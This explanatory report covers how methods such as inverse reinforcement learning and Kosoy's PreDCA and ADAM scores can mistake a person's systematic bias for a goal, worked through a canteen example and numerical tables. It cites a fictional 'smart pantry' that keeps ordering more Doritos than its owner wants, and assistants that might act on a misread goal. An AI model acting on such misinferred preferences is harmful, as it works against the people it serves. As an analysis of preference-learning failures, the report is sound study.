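# When a systematic bias is mistaken for a goal: inferring what partly competent people want

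## What does it mean to mistake a bias for a goal?

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often try to infer what a person wants from only a record of what the person did. The simplest methods assume that people choose well. Others allow for mistakes and look for the goal that a person's choices serve best, even if imperfectly. A characteristic failure of these methods is to treat a mistake as a goal when the person makes it every time the same circumstances come up.

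Suppose Ruth eats lunch at a canteen that has salad and cake every day. The staff keep the cake in the kitchen and will fetch it for anyone who asks, but on some days they also put it out on the counter. Ruth never asks for cake, and on most days she eats salad. But whenever cake is on display, she takes it.

Ruth may want salad every day but give in when she sees cake. Or she may want "salad unless cake is on display", perhaps because the display makes lunch feel festive, in which case she gets what she wants every day of the year. Someone who sees only her tray can't tell which is true. The detail about the kitchen matters because, if the counter were the only place to get cake, it would be just as plausible that she simply likes cake better than salad and takes it when she can.

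### Utility functions, policies and planners

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the agent. In the simplest version, only the order of the numbers matters, so any function that assigns a larger number to the preferred option represents the preference equally well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Here are the two candidates for Ruth's utility function.

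| Lunch | "Salad" | "Salad unless cake is on display" |
|---|---|---|
| Salad, no cake on display | 1 | 1 |
| Cake from the kitchen, none on display | 0 | 0 |
| Salad, cake on display | 1 | 0 |
| Cake, cake on display | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the person's true utility function is "salad". Then "salad unless cake is on display" is a rival utility function, a false candidate that treats the outcome of the bias as something the person wants. Computer scientists usually work with a step-by-step version, the reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. For a single lunch, the utility function and the reward function are equivalent.

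A policy here is the rule for what an agent does in every situation, including those nobody ever observes. Ruth's policy covers the canteen, but also weddings, airport lounges and a buffet in a town she will never visit, so an observer sees only a small part of it.

Something has to turn a person's goal into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call it the planner, and they put all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias into it. A description of Ruth is then a planner-reward pair. One pair combines the reward "salad" with a planner that picks the best lunch unless cake is in view, in which case it grabs the cake. Another combines the reward "salad unless cake is on display" with a planner that always picks the best lunch. Both pairs produce the same policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved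 that this kind of ambiguity is quite general.

### Working back from behaviour to a goal

Economists call the inference from choices to wants revealed preference. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) sets out three assumptions of the standard approach: that a person correctly identifies her options, that her choices fit some consistent ranking (her "behavioural preferences"), and that this ranking is the same as the one she has in mind (her "mental preferences"). If Ruth wants salad and errs, the third assumption fails.

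A person's choices can be perfectly consistent and still mislead an observer about what the person wants. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a man who has a clear idea of what makes him happy but, through some fault in his "operating system", always chooses whatever makes him least happy. An economist could write down a ranking that fits every one of his choices, but it would be the reverse of his real ranking.

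They also give a milder example, in which someone receives two candidates' files in a pile and picks the top one, candidate A's, without reading either. An observer who thinks of the options as "candidate A" and "candidate B" will conclude that the chooser prefers A. How the observer describes the options also matters in Ruth's case. If the observer calls them "salad" and "cake", her choices look inconsistent, because she picks differently on different days from the same two dishes. If the observer treats "cake, on display" as a separate outcome, the inconsistency disappears, but it was the only visible sign that anything might be wrong.

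Inverse reinforcement learning is computer science's version of the exercise. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function (in chess, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss) and trains a machine by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For a task like scrambling an egg, the right reward function is far from obvious, so the inverse method starts from human demonstrations and searches for a reward function that would explain them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work alongside its counterpart in econometrics and find that the two fields, despite separate origins, have converged on similar mathematics. The largest real application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery. Recommendations based on the result improved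 route quality by 16–24%. Route choice suits the method because most people are presumably fairly good at it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring a person's goal is more useful than copying their behaviour when a machine must do better than the person, cope with new surroundings or be open to inspection. A machine that copied Ruth would also take the cake. Asking her what she wants has limits, because people act on many preferences that they could not put into numbers, such as those behind a detailed holiday plan.

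If we can't assume that a person is perfectly rational, we can treat her as a partly competent optimiser. She pursues a goal and does better at it than she would by behaving in most other ways, but not as well as she could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* groups this model with many others that weaken or abandon the ideal of the perfectly rational agent.

### Slips, biases and false beliefs

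"Falls short" covers several different things. One is a random slip, an error with no pattern that a short rule could describe. Ruth, for example, sometimes picks up the wrong plate while she is on the phone. Over a few years, these slips leave her with soup, somebody else's sandwich and occasionally cake, on days that have nothing in common. They add noise to the record of her choices without shifting it far in any one direction.

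A systematic bias is an error that recurs in recognisable circumstances and pushes a person's choices the same way each time. One well-studied example is hyperbolic discounting, a kind of impatience. A person with this bias takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100. The same bias could explain Ruth's lunches. At nine in the morning she would choose salad for noon, but at noon, with the cake in front of her, she chooses the cake.

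Methods of inference usually allow for random errors but not for systematic biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object to the usual assumption that people choose optimally apart from random noise. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. A model that allows only for noise can either treat thousands of cigarettes as random errors that all happened to go the same way, or assign a high value to smoking. The second explanation fits much better. The resulting model may also predict his behaviour very well, so checking its predictions would not reveal a problem.

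False beliefs are different again. Suppose Ruth takes cake because she wrongly thinks the staff put it on the counter only when the salad has run out. She wants salad, and her choice is sensible given what she believes. Once somebody corrects her, she goes back to salad, whereas the smoker already knows the facts and isn't helped by them.

From outside, a false belief can be hard to tell from a goal or a bias. Evans and colleagues describe a diner who takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop that she knows would tempt her. But the route also leads towards a noodle shop, so perhaps she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. She may also just be walking erratically. A belief that someone holds every day can affect behaviour as regularly as a bias does, so Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs among the causes of systematic error,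 which places them in the planner. Evans and colleagues represent beliefs separately, so that their model can estimate them alongside preferences and biases. This is more useful for anyone who hopes to help, because false beliefs can be corrected with information.

### Description length and simplicity

The definition of a random slip used the phrase "a short rule", which needs a measure of shortness. The standard measure is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity (K). An object's description length is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that specifies it.

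Suppose Ruth eats 1,000 lunches, and cake is on display at 200 of them. If a program is given what was on display each day, it can reproduce everything she ate with one short rule, which is to output cake if cake is on display and salad otherwise. The program would be no longer for 10,000 lunches. A colleague also ate cake at 200 of 1,000 lunches, but on days that follow no pattern. A program that reproduces his lunches has to contain the list of those days. There are about 2 to the power 717 ways to pick 200 days out of 1,000, so the list takes roughly 717 bits, and it gets longer as he eats more lunches.

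A simplicity prior turns this measure into probabilities. A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before looking at the evidence, and a simplicity prior gives higher probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. In the usual form, each extra bit halves the probability. If the words "unless cake is on display" add 20 bits (an invented figure), the rival utility function starts out about a million times less probable than plain "salad". How far the evidence from Ruth's lunches can offset this difference depends on how the method scores her competence.

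The blog post *PreDCA* informally describes a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for building AI that assists its user, in which the AI has to work out the user's utility function. Under this proposal, an agent probably has a given utility function if it serves that function relatively well and the function is relatively simple. A good reason to penalise complicated goals is that a table would otherwise count as highly successful, since nothing could be better at being exactly the table it is. The penalty excludes this goal because the goal contains a complete description of the table.

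The same penalty helps keep the mistakes of Ruth's colleague from being read as goals. A utility function that ranks cake highest on exactly his 200 days would make him look flawless, but it would have to include the 717-bit list. The penalty protects Ruth much less, because her bias can be written into her goal in a few words. This report uses "absorption" to mean the error of including a bias in the inferred utility function. Biases are prone to absorption because they are regular.

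K depends on the programming language, which is a serious limitation. In a language with a one-letter word for "salad unless cake is on display", the rival would be the simpler goal. Armstrong and Mindermann note that for any two languages the lengths differ by no more than a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Also, no algorithm can compute K for every object. In practice, people compare rough lengths in an ordinary programming language and hope the gaps are big enough that the choice of language doesn't matter.

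### What a helper does with the answer

Both accounts of Ruth predict the same lunches, so a canteen manager who only wants to know how many salads to make doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters once somebody acts on the inferred goal. Suppose the canteen gives Ruth an assistant, human or machine, to get her what she wants. If the assistant concludes that she wants salad, it will have one ready before she reaches the counter, or ask the staff to leave the cake in the kitchen. If it concludes instead that she wants cake on the days it is displayed, it will hand her cake on those days and count that as success.

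The assistant might go further and have the cake put out every day. Whether it does depends on how Ruth ranks cake on a display day against salad on an ordinary day. Her lunches contain no evidence about that, because the staff decide when to display the cake and she never chooses between the two kinds of day. (Rubinstein and Salant point out the same gap in games, where a player's moves cannot reveal her ranking of outcomes that depend on the other player.) The table gives both lunches a 1. Changing the display-day cake to a 2 would fit her record equally well, but an assistant using that version would have the cake put out every day, and she would never eat salad again.

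*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a similar case, a fictional "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and manages it by buying only a few small bags. The pantry replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more large ones, and the owner eats far more Doritos than he wants to. No one in the story intends to harm him, and the pantry keeps him well supplied with milk. The problem with the Doritos arises because the pantry has learned what he will eat, which can differ from what he wants to eat.

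Kleinberg et al. compare the task to reading sonar. A submarine needs physics to convert the time a sound takes to return into a distance, and inferring what people want from their behaviour likewise requires a theory of how they get from wanting to doing. They argue that more data cannot replace the theory. Observing another thousand of Ruth's lunches would improve predictions of her next one but would not help to decide between the two accounts of her. They see the same problem in software that learns to read X-rays from radiologists' past diagnoses. Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, and software trained to predict their diagnoses will learn from those they made when tired as well as those they made when rested.

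A helper can also mistake a real preference for a bias. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and wonders whether to refill it. Some guests would be grateful, while others hope he will put the bowl somewhere else. Refilling the salad bowl is fine, but removing crisps from the party altogether would be an overreaction. The paper's model counts the preferences of a person's patient, reflective side as the real ones. That is a reasonable assumption, but watching guests eat crisps could not establish it. If Ruth really enjoys cake more when she has seen it on the counter, an assistant that hides it for her own good has misread her as badly as the pantry misread its owner.

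## How does a model of partial competence score candidate goals?

An assistant that knows Ruth's policy must score each candidate goal she might have. Kosoy's PreDCA protocol does this by weighing how well her behaviour serves the goal against how complicated the goal is.

### Building the score

The policy Ruth actually follows has an expected utility under a candidate utility function, U, which is the average of U over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This number means little without knowing what other policies could achieve. Eating 800 salads in 1,000 lunches could be an achievement in a canteen where salad is hard to find, or the least anyone could manage in one that serves almost nothing else.

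So the rule computes the probability that a policy drawn at random from a reference distribution, written ξ (xi), scores at least as high on U as Ruth's. If that probability is one half, she shows hardly any skill at getting U, but if it is only 1 in 1,024, her success is unlikely to be an accident.

Her number of optimality bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of this chance. A chance of one half gives 1 bit, and a chance of one in 1,024 gives 10. The worst possible policy gets 0 bits, because every policy does at least as well. Rubinstein and Salant's imagined man, who always picks whatever makes him least happy, would get 0 bits by his own ranking and the maximum by its reverse, so anyone relying on the score would wrongly infer that he wants to be unhappy. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a related measure that ignores direction, so that a policy that achieves the worst possible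 result counts as no less goal-directed than one that achieves the best. By that measure, the man's choices are clearly not accidental, but the measure can't show whether he was trying to be happy or unhappy.

The last step is to subtract K(U), the description length of the candidate. Written as a probability, the PreDCA rule is

$$\Pr[U] \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\,U(\ulcorner G\urcorner,\pi)\ \ge\ U(\ulcorner G\urcorner,G^*)\,\big]}$$

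Here G is the agent, treated as a program, and G* is the policy it carries out. The corner brackets mark the agent's boundary, where its inputs and outputs cross, and π is a policy drawn from ξ. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". In base-2 logarithms, a candidate's net score is its optimality bits minus K(U). A candidate that scores one bit higher than another is twice as probable.

The rule has the form of Bayes's theorem, with $2^{-K(U)}$ as the prior and the reciprocal of the chance in place of the evidence. It follows roughly from assuming that every number of optimality bits is equally likely in advance, and that only the reference distribution determines the relative probability of policies with the same number. So the model allows for any degree of incompetence but includes no information about which mistakes people tend to make, such as those caused by impatience.

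It also needs a whole policy, but an observer sees only part of one. Infinitely many programs would match the lunches Ruth has eaten so far but produce different behaviour over the rest of her life. PreDCA chooses the program with the highest net score, which favours interpretations in which she pursues a goal skilfully over ones in which she blunders.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference distribution contains only three policies: always eat salad, do what Ruth does, and always eat cake (asking the kitchen for it when necessary). Cake is on display at 200 of 1,000 lunches. The table shows how well each policy does on Ruth's two candidate goals and on a third, plain "cake".

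| Candidate goal | Always salad | Ruth | Always cake | Policies that do at least as well as Ruth's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Salad" | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | Always salad, Ruth |
| "Salad unless cake is on display" | 800 | 1,000 | 200 | Ruth |
| "Cake" | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | Always cake, Ruth |

Keep the invented figure of 20 bits for "unless cake is on display", and say that "salad" and "cake" take 10 bits each.

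If the three policies are equally likely, a policy picked at random has a 2/3 chance of doing at least as well as Ruth on the goal "salad", which gives 0.58 bits. Subtracting 10 leaves a net score of −9.42. For "salad unless cake is on display", the chance is 1/3, which gives 1.58 bits, and subtracting 30 leaves −28.42. "Salad" is therefore 19 bits ahead, or about 524,000 times as probable. Its lead was 20 bits before counting the evidence from her lunches, so that evidence reduced the lead by only one bit.

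If we instead weight the policies by simplicity, each extra bit of description halves a policy's probability. Ruth's policy needs the words "unless cake is on display" just as the rival goal does, so it takes 30 bits, while the other two take 10 each. The two short policies each get almost half the probability, and Ruth's gets about $2^{-21}$, or one part in two million. She now earns 1 bit by "salad" and 21 bits by the rival, for a net score of −9 under both. The extra words add 20 bits to the rival goal's description, but they also make Ruth's policy rarer, which adds 20 bits to what she earns by that goal. A small change could break the tie in either direction.

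"Cake" ties with "salad" under both weightings, even though Ruth eats salad four days out of five. This happens because the reference distribution is tiny. For each goal, exactly one other policy does better than Ruth's, and the scores don't reflect that she is close to the best on salad and far from it on cake. A usable distribution needs many more policies, including plenty of mediocre ones.

### Why the reference distribution matters

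One larger set is every possible sequence of 1,000 lunches, all equally likely, as if a coin flip decided each meal. Against this set, Ruth scores practically 0 bits for the goal "cake", because almost every sequence contains at least 200 cakes. She scores about 283 bits for "salad", because very few sequences contain at least 800 salads.

But a goal that nobody would seriously propose scores higher. It gives 1 if all 1,000 lunches are exactly the ones Ruth ate and 0 otherwise. Only one sequence qualifies, so she earns 1,000 bits. Her policy takes 30 bits to describe, and we can allow another 10 for the instruction to match it. The net score is 960, against 273 for "salad", so the assistant would conclude that Ruth most wants to behave exactly as she does.

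This problem doesn't arise for her colleague, who ate cake on 200 days that follow no pattern. The function that rewards copying him also gains 1,000 bits, but it has to include the 717-bit list of his cake days. Its net score is about 263, which is 10 bits below the score for "salad". Under a uniform distribution, a copying function has a net score of roughly zero when the behaviour has no pattern, and a higher one when a short program could have produced the behaviour.

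Any real person's behaviour comes from a program that is short in this sense. If Ruth chooses among N options, each further choice adds log₂ N bits to the copying function's score before the penalty for its length, and that penalty stops growing once the function contains a full description of her brain. A policy covers every situation she could ever meet, and there are far more of those than bits in a brain. The copying function therefore scores higher than her real goal unless that goal singles out her policy almost as precisely.

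Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, suggest drawing the comparison policies from a simplicity prior. If the shortest description of Ruth's policy is k bits long, her policy has a probability of about $2^{-k}$. A policy drawn from the prior does at least as well as hers with at least that probability, so no utility function can score more than about k bits from her behaviour. The copying function contains a description of her policy, so it is about k bits long itself, and subtracting that length leaves a net score of about zero at best.

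In the canteen, "salad" scores no better than this, which is why the three-policy example ended in a tie. A program can pursue salad perfectly if it contains a description of the goal and a standard instruction to pick the option that ranks highest under it. The program's length is K(U) plus a constant, so the net score can never exceed that constant. A simplicity-weighted score can favour the real goal by a wide margin only if pursuing the goal well takes a much longer description than stating it. Choosing lunch doesn't meet this condition. Chess does if a program has to move within a reasonable time, because the rules for winning fit on a page and a strong, fast player is much longer.

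### From measuring intelligence to inferring goals

The score descends from a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They gave every policy a number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V is the expected total reward of the policy π in each. The weights form a version of the Solomonoff prior, so simpler environments count for more. The policy with the highest possible sum is AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that no computer could run.

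Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a research programme on the mathematics of agents, identifies two limitations of this measure. First, it depends heavily on the choice of programming language (formally, of a universal Turing machine). Kosoy has pointed out that in some languages the "ideal" agent repeats the same action forever, because its prior gives so much weight to the possibility that any other action leads to an inescapable hell. Second, and more important here, the measure treats reward as something the agent observes, so anyone who uses it must already have decided what the agent wants.

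*Updateless intelligence metrics in the multiverse* made the goal a separate input, so a program has one intelligence score for each utility function. Kosoy then proposed reversing the calculation by taking an agent as given and looking for the utility function by which it scores as highly intelligent. The proposal was partly motivated by the observation that people who notice a bias of their own usually think "it was stupid of me to do X", and not "I don't know what I want". This suggested to Kosoy that behaviour can be split into a rational part and an irrational part.

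The proposal met an objection before it had a formula, and the objection still applies. A committee's decisions usually fall short of the best compromise available to its members, so the preferences those decisions serve most effectively may differ from the compromise the members would reach if they kept talking. Finding that compromise may require a model of how they would talk. Kosoy replied that a properly designed method would give most weight to situations in which the agent has time to deliberate. That was a hope about the eventual formula, and PreDCA's rule has no term for deliberation.

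The formula for optimality bits came with *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*:

$$g(G\mid\xi;\zeta,L) \;:=\; -\log \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\,L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\ulcorner G\urcorner,\pi,\zeta)\ \le\ L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\ulcorner G\urcorner,G^*,\zeta)\,\big]$$

Here ζ is the prior over ways the world could be, L is a loss function (the negative of a utility function, so lower is better), and L_pol is a policy's expected loss. Kosoy and Appel call g the agent's "physicalist intelligence". Their inequality uses ≤ because it compares losses, but the PreDCA rule compares utilities and so needs ≥. The public account of PreDCA kept the ≤ until a reader noticed that it would give good agents low scores.

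### ADAM

PreDCA's formula gives a score for each pair of an agent and a goal. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also defines a measure of how far a policy is agentic at all, whatever its goal. Kosoy calls it the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM:

$$g(\pi) \;:=\; \sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi':\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]} K(\pi')\;-\;K(U,M)\Big)$$

M is a universal Turing machine, and ζ with the subscript M is the Solomonoff prior it defines, which represents the agent's beliefs. 𝔼 is expected utility. For a particular goal and set of beliefs, the bracket equals the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as the observed one, minus the combined length of the goal and beliefs. "Sup" means the highest value that any choice of U and M can reach or approach. A policy scores 100 if, for the goal and beliefs that explain it best, the shortest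 policy that does at least as well is about 100 bits longer than the goal and beliefs combined.

Kosoy lists four properties of the score. AIXI's score is infinite because no computable policy does as well. A computable policy π scores at most K(π), up to a constant, because π matches itself, so the shortest policy that matches it can't be longer. Kosoy therefore interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. There are computable policies with arbitrarily high scores in which nearly every bit contributes. Finally, changing the universal Turing machine changes the score by at most a constant, which removes the first of the Legg–Hutter measure's two limitations.

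*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) restates the formula and adds that random policies score close to zero. Kosoy expects this too, but offers it as a conjecture. Proving it would be important because a random policy has a very long description, so the upper limit of K(π) doesn't force its score to be low.

ADAM uses the length of the shortest policy that does as well, where PreDCA's rule uses the chance that a random policy does. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also gives a variant that uses the chance:

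$$g'(\pi) \;:=\; \sup_{U,M}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]\big]}\;-\;K(U,M)\Big)$$

With the beliefs held fixed, the utility function that scores highest here is the one that PreDCA's rule makes most probable. The variant can't exceed ADAM by more than a constant. If the shortest policy that does as well is k bits long, that policy alone gives a chance of about $2^{-k}$, and any other such policies raise the chance and so lower the score. Kosoy slightly prefers ADAM. Whether the two always agree to within a constant is an open problem.

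A program that searches through an enormous number of plans and picks the best can be very short. Because the score cannot exceed K(π), the program's description length, it would score low even if it pursued its goal better than any person could. When a reader raised this problem, Kosoy agreed and called the present version a toy model. A realistic version would count computing time as well as length, for instance by adding the logarithm of the running time, so that searching every string of n bits would add about as much as writing out n bits. This would also rule out the program that plays chess by trying every possible game.

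### Reading off the goal

ADAM searches for goals and beliefs together, and one can sometimes stand in for the other. Ruth might take cake because she wants it, or because she wrongly thinks the salad has run out. In the part of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* headed "Direction 17.5", Kosoy simplifies the problem by assuming that the prior ζ is already known:

$$g_0(\pi) \;:=\; \sup_{U}\Big(\min_{\pi':\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]} K(\pi')\;-\;K(U)\Big)$$

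The candidates for the agent's utility function are the functions with the highest score or close to it. The copying function again scores roughly zero or less, so it is excluded if any other function scores higher. Kosoy offers this as a reply to Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that behaviour alone can't reveal goals. It may not fully answer that claim, because the copying function is only the crudest of the false candidates.

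The inferred goal also must not depend on the choice of programming language. Kosoy doesn't expect this to hold for every policy, since there is no canonical way to say what a rock wants, but does expect it for policies with very high scores. Kosoy made this precise by conjecturing that if two utility functions have the same AIXI policy, they must agree locally, apart from their scale and zero point. The conjecture is false as stated. If any utility function is changed to zero after some action that the agent never takes, the same policy is still the best one, but the two functions assign different utilities to what would have happened after that action. Kosoy suggested that some repaired version might hold.

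Favouring simpler goals can also lead the method to infer something other than what a person wants. One reader of the PreDCA proposal compared two goals. The first is human happiness, defined as certain chemical states of the brain. The second is happiness as people would understand it after much more thought, which rules out keeping everyone's brain in a vat of pleasant chemicals. An average person's behaviour probably serves both about equally well, since hardly anyone gets the chance to put brains in vats. The first is easier to describe, so the rule makes it more probable. This happens even though the person has made no mistake, because their behaviour contains too little evidence to outweigh the penalty for a longer description.

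Kosoy hopes that an AI could take a person's policy and pursue the same goals significantly better than the person does. Kosoy calls this superimitation, and has renamed PreDCA accordingly, first to Physicalist Superimitation and then to Computational Superimitation. Kosoy lists it as one candidate approach in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for the research group CORAL. The scoring formulas appear unchanged since 2023. The papers Kosoy announced in April and June 2025 are on decision-estimation theory and online learning.

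*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that even a complete solution to Direction 17.5 would fall short of superimitation. Presumably the method can recover a utility function almost exactly only as the agency score grows without limit, and such an agent is already optimal, so a helper can't improve on what it does. For any agent with a finite score, the inferred goal may be slightly wrong, and the error could cancel whatever the helper gains by pursuing that goal more competently. Kosoy proposes giving the helper an advantage the person lacks, such as faster hardware. This would make the helper better at pursuing the inferred goal, but it would not make the inference more accurate.

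## When does a consistent error make the wrong goal score higher?

PreDCA's rule subtracts a goal's description length from its optimality bits, so a false goal beats the true one if it fits the behaviour better by more than its extra length costs. Write U for the true utility function, V for the rival and g for optimality bits. V scores higher than U when

$$g(V)-g(U)\;>\;K(V)-K(U)$$

The left side is the rival's gain from counting the person's mistakes as successes. The right side is the number of extra bits needed to write those mistakes into the goal.

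This inequality only rearranges the rule, so we still need to work out how its two sides behave when the mistakes follow a pattern. Numerical examples help with that. The derivations and calculations in this section are this report's own, except where credited to others.

### One hundred lunches

Suppose Ruth eats 100 lunches and cake is on display at 40 of them. She eats 60 salads and 40 cakes. Each lunch that matches a candidate goal counts for one point. The reference distribution is uniform, so we compare her with someone who tosses a coin at every meal.

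By the goal "salad", Ruth scores 60 out of 100. The chance that a coin-tosser does at least as well is

$$\frac{1}{2^{100}}\sum_{k=60}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\;\approx\;0.028$$

which is worth 5.1 bits. By the goal "salad unless cake is on display", she scores 100 out of 100. Only one of the $2^{100}$ possible sequences does that, so she earns 100 bits. The rival's gain is 94.9 bits. If the extra clause costs 20 bits, as before, the rival finishes about 75 bits ahead, and the rule makes it roughly $3\times10^{22}$ times as probable as the truth.

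The margin is so large because 60 heads in 100 tosses is not very unusual. If the goal is "salad", Ruth appears to have little skill at getting it. She reliably gets salad on 60 days and fails on the other 40 for a single reason, but optimality bits depend only on how many points she lost, not on which ones.

Here too, the copying function scores higher than "salad", but anyone checking the output would immediately reject it. "Salad unless cake is on display" is more troublesome because some people have goals like that.

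### The same number of slips

Ruth's colleague also eats 60 salads and 40 cakes, but his cake days follow no pattern. His choices score the same 5.1 bits under "salad". They would score 100 bits under a utility function that ranks cake highest on exactly his 40 cake days, so the gain is again 94.9 bits.

This time "salad" stays narrowly ahead. There are about $2^{93.5}$ ways to choose 40 days out of 100, so it takes 93.5 bits to specify which days they were. Specifying that there were 40 of them can take up to 7 more bits, and the instruction to prefer cake on the listed days adds a little more. The total is slightly over the 94.9 bits gained.

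The two figures are close because both come from picking one sequence out of the roughly $2^{94.9}$ that do at least as well as his by the goal "salad". A goal that he serves perfectly gains 94.9 bits by picking out his sequence, but specifying that sequence also takes about 94.9 bits, unless it has a short description.

Few sequences can be compressed by much. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the standard counting argument in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. There are fewer than $2^m$ binary strings shorter than $m$ bits, so fewer than $2^m$ objects can have descriptions that short. Less than one string in $2^k$ can therefore be compressed by more than $k$ bits. For the colleague, the chance that 40 random cake days would give a rival a 20-bit lead is under three in a million.

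More lunches don't change this. If each lunch is an independent slip with probability p, Grünwald and Vitányi show that the description length of n lunches grows as nH(p), where H is the entropy, $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. For p = 0.4, both the list and the rival's gain grow by 0.97 bits per lunch. Ruth's clause takes 20 bits however many lunches she eats at the canteen.

The same theory has a formal way to separate pattern from noise, but it does not separate biases from goals. It splits the shortest description of an object into a structural part and a random part, where the structural part is the simplest model that doesn't make the whole description any longer. If Ruth gives in to displayed cake and also picks up the wrong plate now and then, the wrong plates go into the random part. "Salad unless cake is on display" goes into the structural part as a single rule, with no division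 between what she wants and how she fails to get it.

### How few mistakes it takes

Forty biased lunches are many more than the rival needs. Suppose the canteen displays cake at only b of the 100 lunches and Ruth takes it every time. Her score by the rival is still perfect, and the rival's gain is

$$\log_2\sum_{k=0}^{b}\binom{100}{k}$$

| Lunches with cake on display | Rival's gain (bits) | Rival's lead after a 20-bit clause |
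|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | −13.3 |
| 2 | 12.3 | −7.7 |
| 3 | 17.3 | −2.7 |
| 4 | 22.0 | +2.0 |
| 9 | 40.9 | +20.9 |
| 40 | 94.9 | +74.9 |

The break-even point lies between three and four biased lunches, and it rises with the length of the clause. A 40-bit clause needs nine biased lunches to save at least as many bits as it adds, and an 80-bit clause needs 27. No clause of 100 bits or more can save that many within 100 lunches.

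Ruth's goal can be misread even if she is reliable on every other day. If she eats 1,000 lunches and gives in on the only three days when cake is on display, the rival goal's gain is 27.3 bits instead of 17.3, and three mistakes are enough for it to score higher. The gain is larger because three mistakes can fall among 1,000 lunches in many more ways than among 100, and the rival goal accounts for the particular three.

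The rival can score higher even if she doesn't give in every time. With 40 display days again, if she gives in on 30 of them, she matches "salad" at 70 lunches (14.6 bits) and the rival at 90 (55.9 bits), so the rival leads by 21 bits after the 20-bit penalty for its extra clause. If she gives in on 25, the two goals tie to within a fraction of a bit. If she gives in on 20, she matches both goals equally often, and "salad" leads by the full 20 bits. As the record gets longer, the rate at which the goals tie falls towards one half, so any temptation she gives in to more than half the time will eventually be included in her inferred goal.

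### More lunches make it worse

The usual remedy for a doubtful inference is more data. Here is how the comparison changes with more data if cake is on display at 40% of lunches and Ruth always takes it.

| Lunches | Bits for "salad" | Bits for the rival | Rival's lead after a 20-bit clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 10 | −11.4 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 20 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 2.2 | 25 | +2.8 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 100 | +74.9 |
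| 1,000 | 32.8 | 1,000 | +947 |

An assistant that watched Ruth for two working weeks would conclude that she wants salad. After a year, it would be practically certain that she doesn't, at least on display days, because the penalty for a longer description stays fixed while the evidence grows by nearly one bit per lunch.

Because of this growth, the rival's eventual lead doesn't depend on the figure of 20 bits, which is invented. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that because K depends on the programming language, a claim about the exact complexity of one object means little, but a claim about how complexity grows is meaningful. In another language the clause might take 500 bits, and the rival would still overtake after about 520 lunches.

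*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof that limits how well even a better method could do with the same record. Take two possible worlds that generate exactly the same distribution of records but differ in which action the person would want. A method that uses only the record has the same chance of picking a given action in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one of them it must be wrong half the time or more. More records of the same kind don't change this limit. If an assistant has only lunch records to decide what to hand Ruth on a display day, a sensible method would leave it about as unsure after 1,000 lunches as before the first. Scoring against a uniform distribution is worse, because it makes the assistant more confident in the wrong answer with every cake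 in the record.

Ordinary statistical methods can go wrong in the same way without any mention of description length. When developers train a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers, they commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal the difference between their rewards. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, asks what this model recovers from people who pay limited attention and also have default leanings, such as a fondness for familiar formats. If the defaults attach to the answers themselves, the log-odds are

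$$\ell_{ij}=\beta\,(R^*_i-R^*_j)+(b_i-b_j)$$

where R* is the reward the person would assign after careful thought, β is how much attention they pay and b is the default pull of each answer. The reward function $r_i=\beta R^*_i+b_i$ fits these choices exactly. The bias has gone into the reward, and the quality of the fit gives no hint of it.

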